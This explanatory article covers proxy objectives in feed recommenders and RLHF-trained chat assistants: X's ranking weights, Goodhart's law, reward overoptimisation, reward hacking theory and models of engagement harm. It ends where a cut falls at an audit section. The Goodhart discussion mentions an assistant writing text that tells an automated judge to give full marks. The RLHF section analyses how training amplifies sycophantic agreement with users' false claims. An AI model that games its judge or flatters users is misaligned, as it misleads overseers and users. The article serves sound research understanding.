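# Proxy objectives in recommender systems and in preference-trained chat assistants

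## What is a proxy objective, and how are feeds and assistants trained on one?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see next from far more than anyone could look through. Recommender systems order the posts in a Facebook or X feed, the videos YouTube offers after the current one, and the rows of films on Netflix. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model (a program that writes text piece by piece by repeatedly predicting what comes next) that its developer has further trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Although these products have little in common, what their developers want from them is hard to measure, so the developers train each system to increase something measurable that usually goes along with it.

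The *goal* is what the designer or the user wants, such as a feed worth the time or advice that is correct and useful. The *proxy objective* is a measurable stand-in for the goal. For feeds, the usual proxy is *engagement*, which covers whatever behaviour the platform can record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. For assistants, it is largely approval, meaning how people, or automated judges standing in for them, evaluate the assistant's replies. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the developer pushes the system towards high proxy scores. The developer can increase it by training the system more, loosening a penalty that held it back, or letting it choose among more candidates.

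Developers train on a proxy mostly because nobody can observe the goal itself when the system needs it. Meta gives Facebook's goal as showing people posts that they "find valuable", which server logs don't record. In a 2023 essay on social media algorithms, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that a company may care about advertising revenue, returning users and perhaps civic aims. But these goals don't help an algorithm choose a post for one person at one moment, because there is no good way to trace so small a decision to its long-run effect. Engagement can be measured almost immediately for every post in the feed. Developers of assistants have a similar problem with observing their goal. It may take weeks to find out whether a suggestion about a rash or a lease was good, and the developer will normally never hear of it.

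Sometimes there is no agreed goal to observe. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires a person has and those they endorse on reflection. A person can want another half-hour of videos and also wish they didn't. Better logging would not settle which desire a feed should serve.

Using a proxy is reasonable, because without one there would be nothing to train on, and people generally do click on things that interest them and prefer correct answers to wrong ones. The worry is that this rough agreement may weaken when a system is trained to maximize the proxy. Goodhart's law expresses this worry as a maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

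### How a recommender builds a feed

Brown describes the process in four stages, following an earlier account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. The platform first removes or flags items that break its rules. It then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 candidates that might interest the user. Next, a model trained on records of past behaviour estimates how the user would react to each candidate, and a formula combines those estimates into a single score for ranking it. Finally, the platform re-ranks the list as a whole, for instance by breaking up a run of posts from the same author.

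The formula in the ranking stage is usually a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here K is the number of kinds of engagement the model predicts, p₁ is the predicted probability of the first kind (a like, say), and w₁ is the number of points the platform awards for it. Some terms are amounts rather than probabilities. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces a formula from leaked TikTok documents that adds up the probability of a like, the probability of a comment, the probability that the video plays at all, and the expected playing time, each with its own weight.

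To see what the weights do, suppose three candidates remain. The platform gives 1 point for a like and 2 for a share, but has not decided whether to give 1 point or 10 for a reply.

| Post | P(like) | P(share) | P(reply) | Score if a reply earns 1 | Score if a reply earns 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| B: guide to a tax form | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
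| C: jibe at a rival football club | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

With the low reply weight the feed runs A, B, C. With the high one it runs C, B, A. The posts are the same, the user is the same, and every prediction could be perfectly accurate in both cases. (The first swap comes at a reply weight of 2.4, where C passes B, and the reversal is complete at 4.)

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicting reactions, a forecasting task with right and wrong answers, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement about what each reaction is worth. According to Milli and colleagues, employees typically set the weights by hand, using controlled trials on live users, surveys and their own intuition. Facebook's 2018 turn to "Meaningful Social Interactions" was a change to such weights.

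Li and Gao also point out that summing reactions makes each one exchangeable for any other at a fixed rate, a property they call engagement fungibility. Post A could overtake post C without drawing any more replies if its chance of a like rose from 0.30 to above 0.80. A platform that regards replies as evidence of thought and likes as evidence of reflex cannot express, with weights alone, that some replies are indispensable.

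According to Brown's paper, no large platform optimises for engagement alone. The paper's simplified formula adds 1 point for a like, 3 for a comment, 10 for a share and 4 per unit of expected viewing time. It then subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. According to the Knight essay, the engagement part may be a small fraction of the code, but it is still the core of the logic.

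### What X has published

Most platforms keep their weights to themselves. X, formerly Twitter, is the exception, and its releases allow a check on the textbook picture.

The first release came in March 2023. According to Li and Gao, the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts for each request, about half of them from accounts the user followed. A light model narrowed the pool, and a large neural network, the "Heavy Ranker", then predicted the probability of each reaction. The score was a weighted sum of these probabilities, with 13.5 points for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. If the post's author then reacted to the reply, it counted as much as 150 likes, according to figures that *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) repeats from the documentation of the time. The formula also gave a high weight to predicted negative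 feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Platforms often adjust such weights, according to the same analysis, and Twitter had already changed its published file once in the short time since the release.

X updated the code in 2025, but the release still doesn't fully show how the live system ranks posts. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code. They found the expected stages of candidate sourcing (which now gathered about 1,700 posts), ranking, filtering and mixing with advertisements. They also found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. The production weights are among the missing pieces. For example, one factor lowers the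 scores of posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow. Its default in the code is 0.75, but the live system may override that value, so readers can't tell how much it lowers scores in practice.

In January 2026 X released a rebuilt system. In the documentation for the code's May update, X (2026) says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning every signal that an engineer had specified by hand. A transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) derived from xAI's Grok reads the user's history of likes, replies and shares, and predicts 15 actions for each candidate post. Eleven are actions such as replying, opening a photo, lingering on a post or following its author. The other four are responses the author would not welcome, namely "not interested", block, mute and report. The score is again a weighted sum, with negative weights on those four.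 Later steps lower the scores of posts from repeated authors and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow.

The May documentation left out the weights, which X published in August 2026. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists the main ones: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 each for a reply, a quotation or a share by direct message, 8 for a follow, −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", about −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. The negative weights are so large because the events are rare. At these weights, a predicted report probability of about 0.2 per cent cancels out a like predicted with certainty.

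The reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5 between the two published sets, while the weights for likes and reposts stayed the same. The invented example above uses the August 2026 proportions, with likes, shares and replies at 1, 2 and 10 points. The 2023 proportions would be 1, 2 and 27, which gives post A a score of 0.61, post B 1.07 and post C 2.30. Post C, the football jibe, leads under both sets of weights, but by less under the newer one. Li and Gao got a similar result at scale when they applied the new weights inside their reconstruction of the 2023 system, using posts from the 2024 US election. The old and new orderings had a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean identical lists. Their simulation leaves out the new prediction model, so it isolates the effect of the weights and doesn't show how much the feed as a whole has changed.

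Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reported that X withheld the Grok-based components that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying spammers would exploit them. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, X has since introduced a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will spend on a post and a retrieval model that looks for posts people read to the end. Time spent is also a form of engagement, but X has not disclosed how heavily it weighs the new models relative to likes and replies.

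### How developers train an assistant on approval

A language model is first trained to continue text. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers first correct this with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which they train the model to imitate good replies that people have written to a range of prompts. This works, but good replies are slow to write and require writers with the necessary skill. Picking the better of two replies is quicker, and people can often do it for replies they could not have written.

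That is the opening for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The model generates two replies to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. After many thousands of such comparisons the developer fits a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the standard link between the numbers and the choices, the Bradley-Terry formula:

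P(y ≻ y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The prompt is x, and y and y′ are the two replies. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. On the right, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for y, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

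The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 4 means nothing without another reply's score to compare it with. The formula also does not distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. If 73 per cent of raters prefer one reply, the gap is 1 point, whether each rater found the choice close or a large group firmly outvoted a smaller one. The score predicts the judgement of the particular people who did the rating, so it reflects truth only as far as they noticed it and cared about it.

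Next the developer trains the assistant to score well. The objective, in Shapira and colleagues' notation, is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL( π ‖ π_base )

A *policy* is a model viewed as a set of probabilities over the replies it might give. The *base policy*, π_base, is the model as it stood before this stage, and π is the model in training. E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward of the replies that π produces. KL is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new distribution of replies has moved from the old one: take the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_base(y | x) for each reply, and average it over the replies that π gives. It is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A large β makes the penalty weak and lets the model travel further in search of reward. (Many other papers write β for the strength of the penalty itself,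 which turns the meaning upside down.)

The penalty exists because the reward model was trained on a limited range of replies, so its scores are unreliable for text unlike the replies raters compared.

The best policy for this objective multiplies the base probability of each reply by e^(β·r), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question with only a number 70 per cent of the time and with worked steps 30 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores these replies at 1 and 2 respectively. With β at 1, worked steps rise to 54 per cent of replies. With β at 3, they reach 90 per cent, and the KL divergence rises from 0.12 to 0.78. Real training only approximates this policy, but it too makes replies that the reward model scores even slightly higher more common as β increases.

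*Best-of-N* gets a similar effect with no further training. The system draws N replies from the base policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N means more optimization pressure. In the arithmetic example, a single draw contains worked steps 30 per cent of the time, the best of 4 contains them 76 per cent of the time, and the best of 16 almost always does. A feed ranker also scores a pool of candidates and puts the highest-scoring one first, but people wrote those candidates.

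Direct preference optimisation does not use a separate reward model and instead trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. Training raises the probability of each preferred reply relative to the base policy and lowers that of the rejected one. Another language model can also act as an automated judge, making the comparisons from written criteria instead of people, and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same.

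Large laboratories train on more than approval, just as platforms train on more than engagement. When a program can check the answer, as with unit tests for code or a proof checker for mathematics, the reward can track correctness directly. Developers also train models to follow rules on safety and conduct. Outsiders seldom learn how much each part of the training counts. Approval matters most where no program can check the answer, as in personal advice, comments on a draft and most ordinary conversation.

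### The signals compared

| Signal | Who produces it | What it records | Where it can part from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Nearly every user, in passing | That a title or picture drew the user in | The click comes before the user has seen the item |
| Watch time | Every viewer, in passing | How long the item held the viewer | People also stay for things they later regret |
| Paid raters' comparisons | People hired for the task | Which of two replies looked better | The rater did not ask the question and may be unable to check the answer |
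| Users' thumbs and emoji | The users who choose to react | How a post or reply struck its reader | Reactions are sparse, and come before anyone has acted on the advice |

Platforms have switched between these signals as each proved unsatisfactory. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012 and ended up with a site full of misleading thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time, under which a video that the user abandons after a minute counts for one minute. Netflix began with star ratings, which are deliberate judgements, and came to rely more on viewing data because there was so much more of it.

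Developers have so far trained assistants mostly on deliberate judgments from paid raters, who read both replies before choosing one. A thumbs-up from a user has the advantage of coming from the person who had the problem, but it is much closer to a like on a post than to a considered comparison. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for a 2025 update of GPT-4o.

Milli and colleagues propose a way to weight such signals. They call a signal value-faithful if users produce it much more often for items they value on reflection than for items they do not. A like is more value-faithful than a click, since people click on bad items as well as good ones. But likes are rarer, which tends to make them harder to predict, and a badly predicted signal adds noise to the ranking. In their model, if nobody is gaming the system, the best weight for a signal is proportional to its value-faithfulness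 divided by the variance of its prediction. For example, if a like is four times as value-faithful as a click but its prediction has four times the variance, the two should get the same weight.

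## Why does harder optimisation of a proxy stop serving the goal?

Even a carefully weighted score only correlates with what users value, and most of the evidence for that correlation comes from ordinary items that no system had selected for their high scores. Goodhart's law describes what happens to the correlation once a system selects items that way. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, made a narrower claim than the popular maxim, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and several often operate at once.

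*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest form. A proxy score is part goal and part error, so a system that picks the highest scores also favours items whose errors raise their scores. The post at the top of a feed got there partly because the ranker's prediction of how much the user would like it was too high. Similarly, the highest-scoring of 16 draft replies is chosen partly because the reward model's score for it is too high. Every inexact measure has this problem, though the effect may be very small.

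*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy outside the range in which anyone checked it. If someone watches videos for half an hour a day, ten more minutes probably means ten minutes enjoyed. If they are still watching at four in the morning, ten more minutes may mean they can't stop. Here the relationship between watch time and enjoyment changes. In other cases, the relationship was always more complicated than the model fitted to it, but the difference was too small to notice among ordinary items. A reward model trained on moderately polite replies may have learned that warmer is better, which was true of those replies, and then give its highest scores to gushing praise.

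*Causal* Goodhart can occur well inside the familiar range. The proxy may be correlated with the goal without causing it, so a developer can raise the proxy without advancing the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, people watch a video site for longer when they are interested, but autoplay adds watch time without adding interest.

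*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent whose aims differ from the designer's. Creators who learn that a reply counts ten times as much as a like can end every post with something people will argue about. An assistant in training could learn to add text to its answers telling the automated judge to give full marks. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their findings might not apply to models that could.

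### Why the size of rare errors matters

The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is noise that is independent of it. Suppose both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected goal value of an item with score m is then

E[ G | M = m ] = m · Var(G) / ( Var(G) + Var(ξ) ) = m / 2

The goal and the noise have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the score. An item that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2, and an item that scores 6 has an expected goal value of 3. On average, the score overstates the goal by 2 points for the first item and 3 for the second, but the second is still the better choice, so selecting harder still helps. If the noise had three times the variance of the goal, a score of 4 would imply an expected goal value of only 1, but a higher score would still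 be better.

Selection weakens the correlation between the score and the goal among the selected items. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal noise this correlation approaches zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. In the example, it is 0.71 across all items and about 0.30 within the top 1 per cent. The score is still good for finding strong candidates, but much worse for ranking the candidates at the top.

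Normal noise is a favourable case because very large errors are rare. Suppose half the items are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are poor, with a goal value of 0. The system keeps every item whose score reaches a cut-off. The table gives the percentage of kept items that are good for three kinds of noise: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential (the chance of an error above x is e^(−x)), and a power law (the chance is 1/x³, for x above 1).

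| Cut-off | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |

At a cut-off of 11, a good item needs an error of at least 10 and a poor one needs an error of at least 11. Under normal noise, the larger error is far rarer, so nearly everything that gets through is good. Under exponential noise, an error one point larger is always less likely by the same factor, so raising the cut-off leaves the mixture unchanged. Under the power law, the chances are 1 in 1,000 for the good item and 1 in 1,331 for the poor one. An error that large can put almost any item above the cut-off, so a high score is evidence of a rare error and only weak evidence of the item's quality. As the cut-off rises further, the percentage of good items falls towards 50, the same as picking at random.

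This would not have shown up in a test with a mild cut-off. At a cut-off of 2, the power-law proxy keeps just over half of all items, and 89 per cent of those kept are good.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where selecting harder on the proxy stops helping, from a strong one, where it does harm. They derive the strong version for noise that follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Rare but enormous errors do less damage when the goal also takes rare but enormous values. For thick-tailed noise they suggest a rough limit on selectivity. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.99, selecting more sharply than the top 14 per cent may be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. A ranker that fills a screen from 1,500 candidates is more selective than that. The damage can be unlimited if the worst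 items have the most erratic scores, because those items then get most of the highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not measure whether errors in real feeds have such tails, but they argue that feedback could produce them. A strong Goodhart's law does appear in their simplified simulation of a recommender that changes its user's preferences. Tests on stored data would not reveal this problem, because the people in the dataset can't react to what the new system shows them.

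### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also be wrong in the same direction for every item because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a proxy that covers only some of the attributes people value. In its example, the true utility of a feed is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. To represent limited attention and screen space, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being very hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

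Suppose the feed starts out chronological, with low revenue and plenty of diversity, and no attribute can fall below zero. With invented starting values, optimisation could then go like this:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Peak of true utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Gain used up | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
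| Peak of proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, harder optimisation greatly improves the feed's revenue and engagement quality and reduces diversity only a little. The losses that come with each further gain in the proxy then grow steadily. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.14, while diversity and well-being fall by a combined 2.

Their general theorem is much stronger than the example. If the proxy omits at least one attribute, optimising it eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the designer includes and whichever algorithm does the optimising. The theorem assumes that people always want more of every attribute, that every attribute uses up resources, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad (formally, that the feasible states above any given level of utility form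 a compact set). At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very far. In the table, the floor of zero limits the loss to about 2 units, but without a floor the loss could continue. Finally, the theorem assumes that the optimiser continues until it has collected all the available proxy utility. Real training stops well before that, and a developer cannot use the theorem to work out how close the turning point is.

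Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to do better. The first is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that every gain in a suitably defined proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to do for attributes nobody has listed. The second is to keep changing the proxy. The paper defines an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. At the start of the example, the sensitivity of revenue is 1/2 and that of well-being is 1/14, so revenue belongs in the proxy. At the peak the two are equal, and the designers should stop or choose other attributes. Improvement is guaranteed only if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. Platforms already revise their weights often, but in this model a revision helps only if it follows what people currently lack, including things that are hard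 to measure.

Adding a term that rewards progress toward a goal can also lead an agent to stop short of it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a model in which an agent gets a large reward, M, for reaching a final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy also gives a reward of M/20 for being at a stepping stone on the way. The agent gets more reward on average by staying at the stepping stone for good. Similarly, a feed rewarded a little for each search and a lot for each successful find could do best by keeping people searching.

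In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return, which would make it safe at any level of optimisation. They show that leaving a few terms out of the goal, or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, usually does not produce an unhackable proxy. When every possible policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant, so that there is nothing to optimise, or if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums use weights that differ by more than scale, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

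This result shows that, among all possible policies, there are two where the worse one has the higher proxy score. Training may never move from the better one to the worse, and a developer choosing between three finished models needs only a proxy that ranks those three correctly. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee that a higher proxy score means a better policy, but it does not prove that every proxy fails in practice.

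### The geometry of a wrong turn

How often training raises the proxy while lowering the true reward depends on the path it takes. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small artificial environments, including grids, cliff edges and branching trees. For each environment, they generated a random true reward and proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. In the rest, the fully optimised policy was at least as good as any earlier one. Because the rewards were random, the percentage can't be applied to feeds or assistants, but the result shows that a rise and fall is common, though not inevitable.

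The pattern has a geometric explanation. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward is a direction in that space, and a policy's expected reward is how far its point lies in that direction.

A walker wants to get as far east as possible but follows a compass that points north-east. On open ground, every 10 metres walked takes them about 7 metres further east. Then they reach a wall that runs 20 degrees west of north, and they can get further north-east only by following it. Every 10 metres along the wall takes them 4.2 metres further north-east but 3.4 metres back west. East is the goal, north-east is the proxy, and walls are the limits of what any policy can do. A policy may meet several of these limits as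 training continues, and each could turn it away from the goal. A wrong turn is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the goal is smaller.

The same picture gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop as soon as

proxy gained per unit of distance moved < sin(θ) × proxy gained per unit when heading straight along the proxy's direction

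In the walk, θ is 45 degrees and sin(θ) is 0.71. The gain per metre by the compass is 1 on open ground but 0.42 along the wall, which is below 0.71, so the walker should stop at the wall. A route with such a low gain has turned so far from the proxy's direction that following it would take the walker away from at least one possible goal within θ of the proxy.

When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule with the correct angle, the true reward never fell from an earlier peak. But the rule stops optimisation when even one possible goal would suffer, though most of the others would still gain, and on average this lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also needs an upper limit on the angle. If the developer's estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and a company that can't measure what its users value will find the angle difficult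 to estimate.

### Which behaviours become more common

For assistants trained with RLHF there is a more specific result, about which behaviours optimisation makes more common. Shapira and colleagues derive it from the optimal policy for the usual objective, which multiplies the base probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales. Let g be 1 if a reply agrees with a false claim in the user's prompt and 0 if it corrects it. The rate of agreement after optimisation is

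E_β[ g ] = E_base[ g · e^(βr) ] / Z, where Z = E_base[ e^(βr) ]

Subtracting the original rate, E_base[ g ], and putting everything over Z gives

E_β[ g ] − E_base[ g ] = ( E_base[ g · e^(βr) ] − E_base[ g ] · E_base[ e^(βr) ] ) / Z

The top of the fraction is the definition of a covariance, so

E_β[ g ] − E_base[ g ] = Cov_base( g, e^(βr) ) / Z

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, agreement increases exactly when agreeing replies are over-represented among the high-reward replies of the base policy. The same derivation applies if g marks any other kind of reply, such as long replies, hedged replies or replies with bullet points.

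Suppose 30 per cent of the base policy's replies agree with the false claim and the rest correct it. The reward model scores agreeing replies at 1 and correcting replies at 0.5. At β = 2, agreeing replies get a weight of 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and correcting replies get 0.7 × e¹ = 1.90, so agreement rises to 2.22 / 4.12, or about 54 per cent. At β = 4, with the same reward model, the weights are 16.4 and 5.2, and agreement reaches about 76 per cent. Because the two scores differ by 0.5, each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

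Amplification also depends on the original rate of agreement, p. Shapira and colleagues observe that it practically disappears when the base policy is confident regardless of what the user believes, because the shift is proportional to p(1 − p). The policy has to be very confident, though. With the scores above and β = 4, an original rate of 1 per cent still rises to about 7 per cent.

Average scores can also mislead. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 3, while every correction scores 0.5. Corrections now have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.3. At β = 0.2 agreement falls slightly below 30 per cent. At β = 2 it reaches 87 per cent, because the exponential weights the few highest-scoring replies very heavily. A developer who checked only the lightly optimised model would conclude that training was reducing the problem.

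Best-of-N has its own version. Let U be the fraction of base replies that score no higher than a given reply. That reply wins against N − 1 other independent draws with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner, so, if there are no ties,

change in the rate of agreement = N · Cov_base( g, U^(N−1) )

The worked example has ties, since all agreeing replies score the same, but it can be solved directly. An agreeing reply wins unless all N draws are corrections, so best-of-N returns one with probability 1 − 0.7^N. Best-of-4 raises the share of agreeing replies from 30 to 76 per cent, and best-of-8 raises it to 94 per cent. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. If agreeing replies scored 0.501 instead of 1, it would return as many of them, whereas at β = 4 the KL-penalised policy would barely move from 30 per cent.

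The formula also applies to a feed ranker, which selects from a list as best-of-N does. A pool of candidate posts replaces the base policy, and g marks angry posts. If angry posts are over-represented among those with the highest predicted engagement, taking the top of a longer list shows more of them, even if nobody writes angrier posts. The formula fits a feed only approximately, because candidate posts are not independent draws and platforms re-rank the list afterwards.

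Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, a gap they trace to the preferences of the people who rate replies. When they applied best-of-N, agreement increased with N on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and decreased on those where corrections had. The theory assumes a perfectly fitted reward and perfect optimisation, so real models might not have moved in the predicted direction. Across all prompts, the model also agreed with the mistaken user more often after full RLHF training than before it.

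## Do people value what engagement ranking shows them?

Engagement is a good proxy for what people value in a feed only if they spend their time on things they are glad to have seen. Often they don't. A party guest can finish a bowl of crisps and still wish the host had put it somewhere else, but a host who notices only the empty bowl will refill it. In the same way, a ranking system that measures only engagement can show people more of what they would rather not have seen.

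*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a model around this example. In the model, a platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy still goes wrong, because it treats what they do as evidence of what they want.

### Long sessions and sudden departures

The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the impulsive self likes the item on the screen, the user goes straight to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, allowing for the time the impulsive self is likely to waste. The model counts only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's value.

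Three quantities describe the content. Its *value*, v, is what an average item is worth to the reflective self. Its *span*, q, is the probability that the reflective self still wants another item after each one. Its *moreishness*, p, is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self want one more. A fourth quantity, W, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.

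A session starts with items the reflective self wants, each bringing a net gain of v − W. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user may still go on for as long as the impulsive self likes each item. These unwanted items bring nothing and cost W each. On average, then,

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the wanted items and the second covers the unwanted ones. Suppose the items are one-minute videos, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The reflective self wants ten videos on average and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes the videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

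| Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Net value per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (would be 34) | 0 (would be −4) |

At a moreishness of 0.95, the session is 29 videos long, almost three times as long as at the start, and worth a twentieth as much. The platform could also have reached 29 videos by finding content with a longer span and no moreishness. That session would be worth 58, but the records of session length would look the same.

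In the last row, the user quits. The reflective self can't end a session while the impulsive self is enjoying it, but it can refuse to start one, and it does so as soon as the expected value falls below zero. Engagement therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where the session's expected value to the user is zero, which in this example is at 30 videos. A platform that tracked only session length would see its longest sessions just before the user deleted the app.

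Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since the reflective self may also value what appeals to the impulsive self. If a video's value rises from 3 towards 4 as its moreishness rises from 0 towards 1, the user does best at a moreishness of about 0.68. Sessions then last 12 videos and are worth nearly 25, compared with 20 when nothing is moreish. Raising engagement helps the user up to that point. Beyond it, the platform can keep lengthening sessions to about 40 videos, at which length they are worth nothing to the user.

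Under the model, a platform can't tell from session length alone whether engagement ranking harms people. The same uncertainty applies to features such as autoplay, which may be harmless with one kind of content and harmful with another.

### Value lost without any lapse of self-control

Engagement ranking can also serve users with perfect self-control poorly. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies users who always pick the best available option. On each visit, the platform offers two items, and the user takes one or leaves. Everyone finds popular items pleasant, while most people find niche items slightly unpleasant and a few find them wonderful. Engagement measures whether the user took an item, but not how much they liked it.

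Suppose 1 per cent of users are fans who value niche items at 99, everyone else values them at −1, and all users value popular items at 1. Because of chance variation between items, a user offered two popular ones chooses one of them about 84 per cent of the time. Identifying fans can therefore raise their engagement by at most 16 percentage points, or 0.16 points averaged over all users. But it makes each of their visits worth about 97 more, which averages to almost 1 per visit across all users. A visit to an all-popular feed is worth only about 1.9.

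When fans of niche items are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows those items, so the platform never finds out who the fans are. Besbes and colleagues instead propose a policy that offers one item of each type until the user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan. If the platform counts each future visit as worth 99 per cent of the one before, this policy gives users 53.4 per cent more value and reduces engagement by 0.12 per cent. If the platform counts only the present visit, the figures are 29.3 per cent and 10.6 per cent.

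The 53 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the rarer an item's fans are, the more they enjoy it, so the average never shrinks. If enjoyment of a niche item had a ceiling, the loss would fade as fans became rarer. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with smoother distributions of taste and a platform that didn't know them in advance. In many cases, but not all, a mixed feed still gave users much more value while giving up very little engagement.

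### An audit of Twitter's timeline

Neither model measures a real feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured one in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

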